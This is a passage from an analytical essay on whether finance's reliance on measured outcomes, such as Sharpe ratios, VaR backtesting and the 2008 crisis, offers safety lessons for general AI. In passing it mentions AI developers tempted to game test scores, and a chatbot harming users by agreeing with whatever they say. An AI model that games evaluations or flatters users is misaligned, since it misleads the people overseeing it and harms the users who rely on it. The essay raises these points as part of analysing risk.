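Better strategies can be identified sooner, but short records can still mislead. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026), a simulation study of trading losses, generated three-year records for strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, twice that of the fund above. Some of those records ended below zero. Real markets are just as noisy. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* calculates a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the stock market's ratio from 2011 to 2020, so even ten years of exact prices can't establish whether the market's reward for risk was modest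 or excellent.

A robotaxi company can speed up its safety test by adding cars, but an investment fund that puts twice as much money into the same trades still gets only one year of market history per year.

Picking the best performer after the results are in makes the problem worse. Andrew Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers funds whose managers have no skill, so that every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The best of five such funds will show a ratio of 1.16 on average, and the best of 30 will show 2.04. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) found the same effect in a real search of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a ratio of 0.28, which was no better than the luckiest of 901 worthless rules might have done. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) write in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* that professionals still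 get this wrong, and they call the usual inferences from Sharpe ratios "routinely flawed".

### Losses that have not happened yet

This kind of luck matters less as the record gets longer. The risk of a rare, very large loss is harder to account for, because the record may contain no sign of it.

Imagine a strategy that gains 0.5% in most months but has a 1% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly return is

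0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% ≈ −0.1%

so it loses money in the long run. The chance of getting through one month without the big loss is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 60 months is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If a thousand managers adopt the strategy, about 550 of them will have made money every month for five years. Each of those will have turned $100 into about $135. A manager who has one bad month will have about $54 left.

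Checking the t-statistic does not help here. If returns in ordinary months have a standard deviation of 0.5%, and we ignore interest on cash, a manager who has avoided the big loss shows an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 and, after five years, a t-statistic of about 7.7. An honest fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 240 years to reach the same t-statistic.

Statisticians do have a correction for lopsided returns, which Lopez de Prado (2017) sets out. It gives the standard error of a Sharpe ratio *SR*, estimated from *n* observations, as

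√[(1 + *SR*²/2 − γ₃*SR* + (γ₄ − 3)*SR*²/4) / *n*]

Here γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when the rare large moves are losses, and γ₄ rises with the frequency of extreme moves in either direction. Negative skewness correctly makes a positive ratio less certain. But analysts have to estimate the skewness from the same record they use for the ratio, and a five-year record that doesn't include the big loss won't show the negative skewness.

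The strategy breaks even if the monthly chance of the big loss is about 0.83%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that, an investor would need about 3/0.0083 months, or 30 years, without the loss, according to the formula used in the last section for a fleet without a fatal crash. Estimating the probability itself takes more data than putting an upper limit on it. Lo calculates that an analyst needs 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years to within two percentage points either way.

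Lo also built a strategy of this kind using real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. His imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, so selling one is like selling insurance against a fall. Lo set the level about 7% below the current price and renewed the contracts every few months.

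| January 1992 to December 1999 | Option-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund's t-statistic is about 5.5 by the usual test. Only the last row of the table shows any sign of danger. In August 1998 the index fell by 8.9% and the fund lost twice as much, then lost another 16.2% in September. It still finished the year up 87%. An investor who looked only at annual results would have seen eight good years and no sign of how much the fund could lose in a larger fall in the index.

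Lo objects only to investors who sell this insurance without knowing the risk they are taking. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, take on similar risks from hurricanes and earthquakes, but they estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost, and they set aside capital to match.

He also doesn't think that a list of the fund's holdings would always reveal the risk. A second imaginary fund never sells an option. It buys more of a share when the price falls and sells when the price rises. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put option, though they look like an ordinary bet that prices will recover. With 500 different shares in the portfolio, an investor could read every position each week and miss the pattern.

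### Why pay contracts don't fix it

To remove a manager's reason to run such a strategy, investors would need a contract that bases pay on more than past returns. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proves that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

The proof shows how an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one. Suppose a skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10% every year. To match those results, an unskilled manager, whom Foster and Young call a mimic, sells options each year that will wipe out his fund with a probability of at most 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9%. He invests what the buyers pay him. If the options expire without a payout, the fund is 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, and he can report the same return as the skilled manager. On average he has added nothing,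 because a 10/11 chance of having 1.10 times the money is worth what he started with.

The mimic has a 38.6% chance (1/1.10¹⁰) of keeping this up for ten years. Foster and Young's *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, calculates his pay on a $100 million fund under a common contract that gives the manager 2% of the fund each year and 20% of the excess gains. He can expect to earn more than $40 million over the decade without adding any value, while the skilled manager would earn over $80 million.

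The usual reforms to bonuses don't stop a fund manager whose fund grows every year until it collapses. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but his fund does that every year before the collapse. Others postpone the bonus to the end. He then loses it if the fund fails, but if the fund survives, he gets a share of a much larger fund.

Any penalty for failure large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager. Suppose that each manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. The mimic has a 61.4% chance of losing his deposit, an average loss of $6.1 million, and a 38.6% chance of collecting his fees, so the job is worth taking if the fees exceed 6.1/0.386, or about $15.9 million. The skilled manager will never forfeit her deposit, but she can't invest it while it is locked away. At 10% a year above the safe return, it would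 have earned her an extra $15.9 million over ten years, so she also needs at least that much in fees.

The argument assumes the mimic cares only about his average earnings, but many people would not accept a 61% chance of ruin. Foster and Young answer that a cautious mimic could spread his risk by running several funds under different names. They also point out that he doesn't have to be dishonest. A manager who sincerely believes he has outsmarted the market, but has only been lucky so far, produces the same record as a fraud.

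The proposed remedy is for skilled managers to explain their strategies and give investors verifiable information about the risks. Even investors with perfect data on returns need to understand how the manager earned them. For this kind of risk, the measured outcome misleads people, which counts against Premise 1's claim that finance is safe because it measures outcomes.

### Other people's losses

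A firm's profit counts only its own gains and losses, so the firm can increase it by taking risks whose losses others will bear. Waymo's crash rates, by contrast, include injuries to people in other cars.

Borrowing is the simplest way for a bank to raise its returns by taking more risk. A bank with £100 of loans and other assets might fund them with £10 of shareholders' money (equity) and £90 of debt. If the assets earn £1 after costs, the return on equity is 10%. With £5 of equity and £95 of debt, the same £1 is a return of 20%. The bank is no better at lending, but a 5% fall in the value of its assets now wipes out the shareholders, where before it took a 10% fall. If the assets fall by 8%, the shareholders lose £5 and the bank's lenders or the state bear the remaining £3.

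British banks followed roughly this course. *The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (2010), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and two colleagues, traces the banks' return on equity from about 7% in the decades before 1970 to more than 20%. Nearly all the increase after 2000 came from borrowing, while the return on assets stayed flat or fell. At the peak, the world's major banks had assets of more than 50 times their equity on average, so a 2% fall in the value of those assets would have ruined a typical bank. Haldane and his colleagues conclude that the high returns were largely payment for taking risks, and that investors and regulators mistook them for a rise in productivity.

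Some firms sold insurance against rare disasters, much as Lo's imaginary fund did. The capital markets business of AIG, an American insurer, reported operating income of $2.3 billion for 2003 to 2006, partly from insuring other firms against defaults. In 2008 alone it lost about $40 billion, roughly 17 times that income.

National statistics went wrong in a similar way. In the last quarter of 2008, with the banking system close to collapse, the officially measured output of British finance grew at the fastest pace on record. This was partly because banks had raised their interest rates to cover the defaults they expected. Statisticians treat the gap between a bank's lending rate and a risk-free rate as payment for its services, so they counted the extra charge for risk as extra output.

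Haldane and colleagues put the cost of the crisis at between one and five times the world's annual output, counting future losses. No bank's accounts include that cost. *Socially useless finance* (2017) explains how public support encourages the risk. When governments guarantee deposits, and lenders expect governments to rescue any large bank, people lend to banks at lower interest rates than the risk warrants. Banks then lend more and have a reason to grow bigger.

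Profit used to be more closely tied to risk. In the mid-19th century most British banks were partnerships with unlimited liability, so the partners had to pay the bank's debts from their own fortunes. Equity often amounted to half of all liabilities, as Haldane notes in *Control rights and wrongs*. A partner's lifetime income therefore reflected far more of the harm his bank could do. How well profit measures risk depends partly on who is legally liable for losses when a bank fails.

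Three years before the 2008 financial crisis, Raghuram Rajan (2005) described in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* how incentives in finance had changed. Bankers had once been conservative because depositors could withdraw their money at any sign of trouble, and because they earned a fixed salary and so had little to gain from gambling. Rajan thought this arrangement was safe but very inefficient. Competition and performance pay had since given investment managers a reason to take risks that made money in most years and lost a great deal in a few. Donald Kohn (2005), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He wrote from what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which placed great trust in private interest. But private interest restrains risk-taking only to the extent that the people taking the risks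 bear the losses, and Rajan argued that many of them no longer did.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for improving it. It explains part of what happened with return on equity, which had been a reasonable sign of a well-run bank while few banks set out to raise it for its own sake. Then banks around the world began to compete on it. A bank whose assets earned less each year could keep up with its rivals only by borrowing more, so its return on equity rose as its business got worse. AI developers can face a similar temptation with test scores.

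The Bank of England's *Small lessons from a big crisis* recommends paying more attention to the return on assets, which borrowing does not inflate. This measure would have exposed much of the problem in Britain, but not the risk at a bank that bought high-yielding loans with a small chance of collapse, because such loans also raise the return on assets until they fail.

### The errors that profit does catch

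Profit still exposes many mistakes quickly. Suppose a software fault costs a trading firm an average of 0.01% on each trade, while the result of a single trade typically varies by 1% either way. By the same calculation as before, the t-statistic reaches 2 after 40,000 independent trades. A firm that makes 10,000 trades a day would have good evidence of the fault within four days, but a fund that makes ten trades a week would need more than 75 years.

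How quickly an error is discovered depends on how often it shows up and whether customers can see it for themselves. Haldane and colleagues compare banks with a second-hand car dealer who sells bad cars. Buyers soon notice, and the dealer goes out of business. A bank that charges too little for risk may go on doing so for years, because nobody can see the risk in a loan as they can see a broken gearbox.

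For profit to reveal an error, the firm must also bear the cost. If a bank's software overcharges every customer by a few pence, the error happens thousands of times a day but increases profit, so the bank is more likely to learn of it from a complaint than from its accounts. Profit is therefore good for detecting frequent errors that promptly cost the firm money, such as badly priced trades or orders sent twice.

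When disasters are rare, managers can even lose clients for making the right decision. A manager who refuses the strategy with the hidden 60% loss and keeps the money in cash will probably have earned less after five years than most managers who accepted it. Clients who judge by results will move their savings to those competing managers. Banks had good reason to want an estimate of losses that had not yet appeared in their profits, and by 2008 they relied on statistical models for this.

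## How risk models failed in 2008

Most large banks estimated their trading risk with Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a given probability of exceeding over a given period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of £10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks could check this forecast against each day's result, but in 2007 and 2008 many forecasts were badly wrong.

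### From past prices to a forecast

A common way to calculate VaR, called historical simulation, has four steps.

1. The bank lists everything it holds at the close of trading.
2. It looks up how prices changed on each of the last 500 trading days.
3. It works out what tonight's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of those days.
4. It ranks the 500 results. The 99% VaR is the loss that only the five worst results exceed.

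Other banks fit a bell curve, or normal distribution, to past returns, which puts the 99% VaR 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Either way, the bank assumes that tomorrow's market will behave like the market in its sample. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. *WARNING* (2010), an essay on how finance imitates physics, lists stationarity and the bell curve among critics' main targets after the crisis.

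The Swiss bank UBS calculated its VaR from the previous five years of prices, and by the middle of 2007 most of those years had been calm. If a bank's returns follow a bell curve and their volatility doubles overnight, the old VaR lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the average return. Losses will then exceed it on about 12% of days instead of 1%, which is about 31 days in a 250-day trading year instead of the expected two or three.

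### Testing the forecast

Backtesting means checking a risk model by comparing its past predictions with what then happened. For VaR, the bank counts exceptions, which are days when it lost more than the VaR. A correct 99% model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If the true chance of an exception is *p* and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

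where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250.

A model that is wrong by a factor of two, so that losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, should average five exceptions a year. Its chances of having zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. It therefore has four or fewer in 43.9% of years, which is an ordinary result for a correct model.

These probabilities come from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), in which the Basle (now Basel) Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, turned the count into a rule. The committee could not find a single cut-off that would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones, so it sorted results into green, yellow and red zones.

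| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for a correct model | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A bank in the green zone faces no penalty. In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally makes the bank hold more capital unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is nearly automatic, and the bank must start to repair the model. The current rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) keep the same boundaries between zones.

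More data would make the test more accurate. If a supervisor used four years of results and set the boundary in the same way, the model with twice as many exceptions as it should have would pass only about 10% of the time. But the supervisor would have to wait four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed its portfolio and its model.

The count also doesn't reflect how large each loss was. A daily loss that exceeds the VaR by £1 and one that exceeds it by £1 billion each count as one exception. The committee tells supervisors to worry more about the second, but both count equally when a model is assigned to a zone.

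### What the banks reported

Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) collects the exceptions that eight large banks disclosed to the American securities regulator. Northstar sells risk software, so it has an interest in finding fault with banks' own models, but anyone can check the filings. The table shows the exceptions each bank reported, with the number expected from a correct model in brackets. Some banks used 95% VaR, which should produce about 13 exceptions a year. Some years are missing.

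| Bank | 2002–2006 | 2007–2008 | 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2 (8) | 16 (5) | 3 (15) |
| Bear Stearns | 0 (50) | 27 (13) | – |
| Citigroup | – | – | 1 (8) |
| Credit Suisse | 3 (10) | 34 (5) | 0 (13) |
| Goldman Sachs | 4 (38) | 23 (25) | 6 (76) |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2 (13) | 11 (5) | 14 (76) |
| Lehman Brothers | 1 (13) | 4 (13) | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 0 (10) | 33 (25) | 6 (76) |
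| All | 12 (141) | 148 (91) | 30 (264) |

The models overstated the risk of an ordinary day before the crisis, and most of them understated the risk during it. Northstar thinks this was partly because the models adjusted slowly, since several banks gave a price change from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. Another possible reason is that the Basel rule penalises a bank for too many exceptions but never for too few.

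UBS is an extreme case. It had no exceptions from 1999 to 2006. A correct 99% model would have had about 20 in that period, and the chance of it having none is about one in 500 million. UBS then had 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. If returns follow a bell curve, 50 exceptions in a year imply the bank's real volatility was about 2.8 times what its model assumed.

Pooling the years can hide errors in both directions. Bank of America had 21 exceptions over 11 years, against an expected 28, a difference well within the range of chance. But 14 of the 21 came in 2007, leaving only 7 for the other ten years. A supervisor who looked only at the total would have passed a model that was wrong in nearly every year.

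A bank can also do well on this test and still collapse. Lehman Brothers reported four exceptions in 2007, when it should have had about 13, and went bankrupt in September 2008. Northstar explains that the count could not have given a warning, because if a bank doubles all its positions, its VaR and its losses both double and the number of exceptions stays the same. Backtesting measures whether a bank's forecasts are accurate, and a bank can forecast accurately while taking more risk than it can survive.

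A single large loss is harder to interpret. Philippe Jorion, an economist who writes about VaR, points out that UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007 and asks whether that alone shows that its risk management had failed. *WARNING* describes a trading strategy so volatile that losing half its value in a year would be unremarkable, though a sensible investor would still trust it less afterwards. UBS had better evidence than one bad year, because dozens of its forecasts had also failed. Its own inquiry, described in Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, concluded that relying on VaR had been "inappropriate". UBS analysts had warned about risky home loans in 2007 while the teams that traded securities backed by those loans were asking for higher risk limits.

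### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues calculated the odds in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008), assuming that losses follow a bell curve.

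| Size of loss | A bell curve implies one such day in every |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Goldman Sachs reported 25-standard-deviation market moves on several days in August 2007. If returns were normally distributed, the chance of one such day would be about the same as that of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

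It is far more likely that Goldman's model was wrong than that the firm was that unlucky. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses a similar excuse from partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what they called a 10-standard-deviation event. Taleb suggests treating such an event as evidence about the model used to measure it. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that returns follow a bell curve, and the alternative is a distribution that gives such a loss a chance of one in a million. Under a bell curve, the chance is less than one in 10²³. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bell curve is right falls from 99.9% to less than one in 100 trillion after the loss.

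Dowd and colleagues consider the defence that real losses have fatter tails than a bell curve, meaning that extreme days are more common. They reply that this makes no practical difference, because moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave the event impossibly rare. But fatter tails can move it much further than that. Analysts often describe daily returns with the fatter-tailed Student's *t*-distribution. With four degrees of freedom, a common choice, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 1.9 in a million, or one trading day in roughly 2,000 years. Several such losses in a row would still be astonishing if the days were independent, but turbulent days tend to come together.

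Ten years of prices contain about 2,500 trading days, which is enough to estimate the losses on an ordinary bad day, where both curves give roughly the same answer, but far too few to show which curve is right about the worst day in 2,000 years. Banks could therefore learn very little from daily records about their tail risk, which is the risk from rare outcomes far worse than usual.

### Five loans that fail together

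VaR also treated many mortgage securities as nearly riskless because credit rating agencies had given them the top grade, AAA, and their prices had hardly moved. Those ratings depended on estimates of how likely borrowers were to default at the same time.

Nate Silver explains the problem in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) with five mortgages, each of which has a 5% chance of default. Suppose a bank sells a security that loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million. If the loans always default together, it is one in 20. The security is 160,000 times riskier in the second case, though each loan has the same 5% chance of default in both.

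Real loans fall somewhere between the two. Imagine that one year in ten is a bad year for house prices, in which each loan has a 32% chance of default, and that in other years the chance is 2%. The average is still 5%. The chance that all five fail in the same year is now

0.1 × 0.32⁵ + 0.9 × 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00034

or about one in 3,000. That is a thousand times the figure for independent loans. An analyst whose data happened to include no bad year would do much worse. She would see defaults of 2% a year with no sign that they came together, and would put the risk at 0.02⁵, or about one in 310 million. The chance that five years of records include no bad year is 59%.

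In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford examined how such errors grow. They simulated pools of a hundred bonds that a bank divides into layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after those below it are wiped out. A small mistake about the chance of default would barely change a single bond's rating but could greatly change the risk of a tranche. When banks pooled tranches from many such deals and divided them up again, the errors grew further. The five loans show why small mistakes grow. If the true chance of default is 10% instead of 5%, each loan is twice as risky, but the security that fails only if all five default is 2⁵, or 32, times as risky, assuming the defaults are independent.

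The rating agencies' records came largely from years of rising house prices, and the banks that created the securities paid the agencies' fees. According to Silver, Standard & Poor's estimated that an AAA-rated collateralised debt obligation (a security made from pooled debts) had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them did, more than two hundred times the forecast. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the American government, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

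Downgrades and losses are different outcomes, however. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA-rated securities made directly from home loans, without the second round of pooling, had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Many of the ratings look poor judged by downgrades but fairly good judged by missed payments. In 2008, though, a fall in the market price of these securities could ruin a bank that had borrowed heavily to buy them, whatever they paid out later.

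### When banks choose their own numbers

Mistakes about correlation can be honest, but banks also had a reason to prefer low estimates of risk. The second Basel agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares loans under the two sets of rules, which was possible because German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates, and the bias was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk that the models left out.

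A supervisor would struggle to prove this from one bank's record. Suppose a bank predicts that 2% of its 1,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 2.75% do. That is 27 or 28 defaults instead of 20. Even if borrowers defaulted independently, an honest bank with a correct model would have 28 or more defaults about one year in twenty. In a recession borrowers default together, so an honest bank could have many more. Trading losses arrive daily while defaults arrive slowly, which may be why banks overstated risk in their VaR and understated it on their loans.

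Jón Daníelsson had also warned before the crisis, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), that a model built on past prices can fail once regulators make everyone act on it. Prices depend on what people do, whereas forecasting the weather doesn't change it. Suppose that many banks hold the same shares and each is at its VaR limit of £10 million. If volatility doubles, each bank's VaR rises to £20 million and it must sell half its shares. These sales push prices down, which raises volatility again and forces more sales, so the market becomes more dangerous even though each bank has followed a prudent rule.

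*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) draws on research by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo into fund losses in August 2007. One or more large funds that traded by computer model had to sell quickly, and their sales caused losses at other funds that had independently chosen similar shares. The funds had no formal connection, so none could have found the risk by studying its own record.

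### What follows for general AI

The crisis is further evidence against premise 1, that assurance in finance works because people measure the outcomes. Although the banks recorded their losses precisely, many didn't know how much they could lose.

But measurement did give clear evidence that UBS's risk model was wrong, though too late for UBS to avoid the losses, because few people still wanted to buy its mortgage securities. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, a year before Lehman failed. A correct model would have had fewer than one, and 16 exceeds the red-zone limit for a whole year. If a developer of general AI badly underestimated how often its models cause some harm spread thinly over many people, there might be no such count to reveal the mistake.

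A defender of the original argument can therefore use 2008 as evidence. Bankers had decades of prices, daily feedback and strong financial reasons to avoid ruin, yet they misjudged the risk of extreme losses. People who estimate the risks of general AI have much less evidence, so we should expect them to do worse. This is a fair point about numerical estimates, and it supports the weak reading, which concerns lessons that need a measured rate.

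The failure of risk models in 2008 can't support the claim that no safety lessons from finance apply to general AI, because it is itself a lesson from finance. Anyone who distrusts AI risk estimates because bankers' estimates failed is applying a lesson from a field with measured outcomes to one without them. The detailed lessons also carry over. For example, an analyst doesn't need a harm rate to ask whether several safeguards might fail for the same reason before multiplying their probabilities together.

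Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in their own names, apply the point about correlation to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default and the amount lent. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the damage spreads. They then consider many agents built on the same model. If a fault in that model affects all of them at once, adding more agents doesn't spread the risk, just as a sixth loan would not have helped if all the loans failed together.

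The numbers in their preliminary paper are illustrative, and the researchers call calibrating them to real data the central open problem. Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation has the same limitation because its data are synthetic. The simulated risk that two trading agents suffer large losses together rises from 39.2% to 79.3% when their trades become crowded. These researchers can use methods from finance to reason about shared failures in AI, but they lack the records needed to estimate how likely such failures are.

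### How far the repairs have been tested

Finance might still seem to have an advantage over general AI, because the losses of 2008 were so plain that regulators had to correct the rules. If the corrections worked, measured outcomes did make finance safer, but only after the losses had occurred.

One correction replaced VaR with expected shortfall in the formula for trading capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, which the Basel Committee defined as the worst 2.5%. Two portfolios can have the same VaR of £10 million even if one loses £11 million on its worst days and the other loses £500 million. Expected shortfall captures that difference. But 2.5% of a 250-day year is about six days, so the estimate depends on very few observations. Regulators also still backtest by counting VaR exceptions, because an average of rare losses is harder to check against what happened.

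Another correction was to rely more on stress tests, in which a bank calculates what it would lose in an imagined disaster, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices. Nobody has to estimate how likely the disaster is. Northstar objects that stress tests can't be backtested, since the disaster usually doesn't happen. This is a real weakness, but it also counts against premise 1, because finance responded to its worst recent failure of measurement by relying more on a method that produces no measured outcome to check.

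Designers of stress scenarios tend to start from the last crisis. The Basel Committee's rules (2020) name particular weeks in 2008 and 2009 as the reference periods for securities whose value depends on whether many borrowers default together, though the committee can change those periods. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. It had bought safe government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and then its depositors withdrew their money. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank would not have faced the Fed's stress test until 2024.

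From 2009 to 2014 the banks in Northstar's data reported 30 exceptions when correct models would have had 264, so their VaR was once again too high in calm markets. The old backtest faced harder conditions in 2020, when the pandemic shook markets. Exceptions rose sharply, and the European Central Bank temporarily eased the capital requirements that depend on them. More recently, Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported that the rule had raised JPMorgan's requirement after tariffs unsettled markets. Bankers said that exceptions were unavoidable in such conditions. The rule worked as intended, but losses of $631 million across several banks are tiny compared with those of 2008.

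Countries also don't all apply the same corrections. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares how the European Union, Britain and the United States have adopted the final post-crisis rules, including those on trading models, and describes the result as fragmented. None of these systems has yet been through another collapse on the scale of 2008, so there is much less evidence that the corrections control tail risk than that they were needed.

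American regulators have also rewritten one of the main corrections made after 2008. In guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, they told banks to have people independent of a model's developers check it and to keep monitoring it in use. The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of those regulators said that the new version "does not set forth enforceable standards", and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG, the accounting firm, adds that supervisors can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

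The revised guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks should manage these models, so the exclusion leaves open whether lessons from finance apply to general AI.

Aldridge and Krawciw explain that SR 11-7, the older guidance, fits AI trading agents badly because it was written on the assumption that a model would stay much the same between reviews. These agents may retrain every month, or depend on another company's model that changes without notice. A bank can measure their profits and losses as exactly as a human trader's, so a lack of measured outcomes can't be what makes the guidance hard to apply.

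## Why many harms of general AI are hard to count

A bank can read an AI trading agent's losses from its accounts, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the harm done by a chatbot's bad advice. Diffuse, delayed and unmeasurable harms are different problems with different remedies, though people who doubt that safety lessons carry over often use the three words almost interchangeably. A harm can be spread too thinly for any single case to reveal it and still happen within a week, while a harm that takes ten years to appear may be obvious when it does.

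### Harm that no single case reveals

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people or institutions that no single event shows it. Suppose 5% of adults become depressed in a given year, and using a certain chatbot raises the figure to 5.1%. Among 100 million users, that makes 100,000 extra cases. But 5 million of those users would have become depressed anyway, so the chatbot caused only 1 in 51 of the cases among its users, and a doctor can't tell from a patient whether theirs is one of them.

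The extra cases appear only when someone compares users with similar people who don't use the chatbot. If the two groups' true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1% would take about 750,000 people in each group. If the chatbot raised the rate to 6%, about 8,200 per group would be enough.

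A company with 100 million users has plenty of people to study, but it may struggle to find a fair comparison. Lonely people may use chatbots more than others, and loneliness makes depression more likely. A bias of a tenth of a percentage point could hide chatbots' effect on depression or create a false one, and a larger sample would not remove it. Researchers can avoid the bias by randomly assigning who uses the chatbot, if people agree to take part.

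Harm spread thinly across many people is difficult but not impossible to count. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of opioid painkillers, which led to an epidemic of addiction that researchers could measure and model. This was easier than measuring harm from chatbots because a blood test can detect an opioid in someone who has died of an overdose, but no test can detect a chatbot's advice.

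Harm can also have many causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control that comes from many AI systems spreading through society, with no single agent or defining event behind it. In its example, AI replaces human workers until many people can't afford basic necessities. Statisticians could easily see this harm by counting the unemployed every month, but they would have much more trouble tracing it to a particular system. According to the paper, managing this risk will therefore likely consist largely of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

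### Harm that appears after the system has gone

Carpenter and colleagues mention JAK inhibitors, a group of new drugs that may carry a higher risk of cancer. Cancer can take years to develop, but doctors may still be prescribing the same drug when researchers learn whether it raises the risk. An AI model will probably have been replaced by then. If a harm takes three years to appear and a developer releases a new model every six months, the first results will be for a model six releases out of date.

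Old results can still be useful if newer models share the cause of the harm. If only one version had the flaw, the flaw is gone and the evidence comes too late to help that version's users. But if people were harmed because the model agreed with whatever they told it, and its successors do the same, a study of the old model is also evidence that the new ones may cause the same harm. Waymo also has to consider whether old results still apply when it pools miles driven by different versions of its software, though it learns about most of its crashes immediately.

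Delay also makes a harm look rarer than it is when a product is growing. If a harm appears three years after use, and a chatbot's use doubles every year, this year's cases come from a year when use was an eighth of today's. Dividing this year's cases by this year's use therefore underestimates the rate by a factor of eight. Lenders can make the same mistake when a bank expands quickly, because most of its loans are new and few of those have had time to go bad. Its default rate looks low until the growth slows.

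An analyst can correct this error by matching each case to the period when the person used the product. The date of a loan is on the contract, but for a chatbot the analyst would need to know which models the person had used years earlier, and perhaps what they had talked about.

### Harm without an agreed unit

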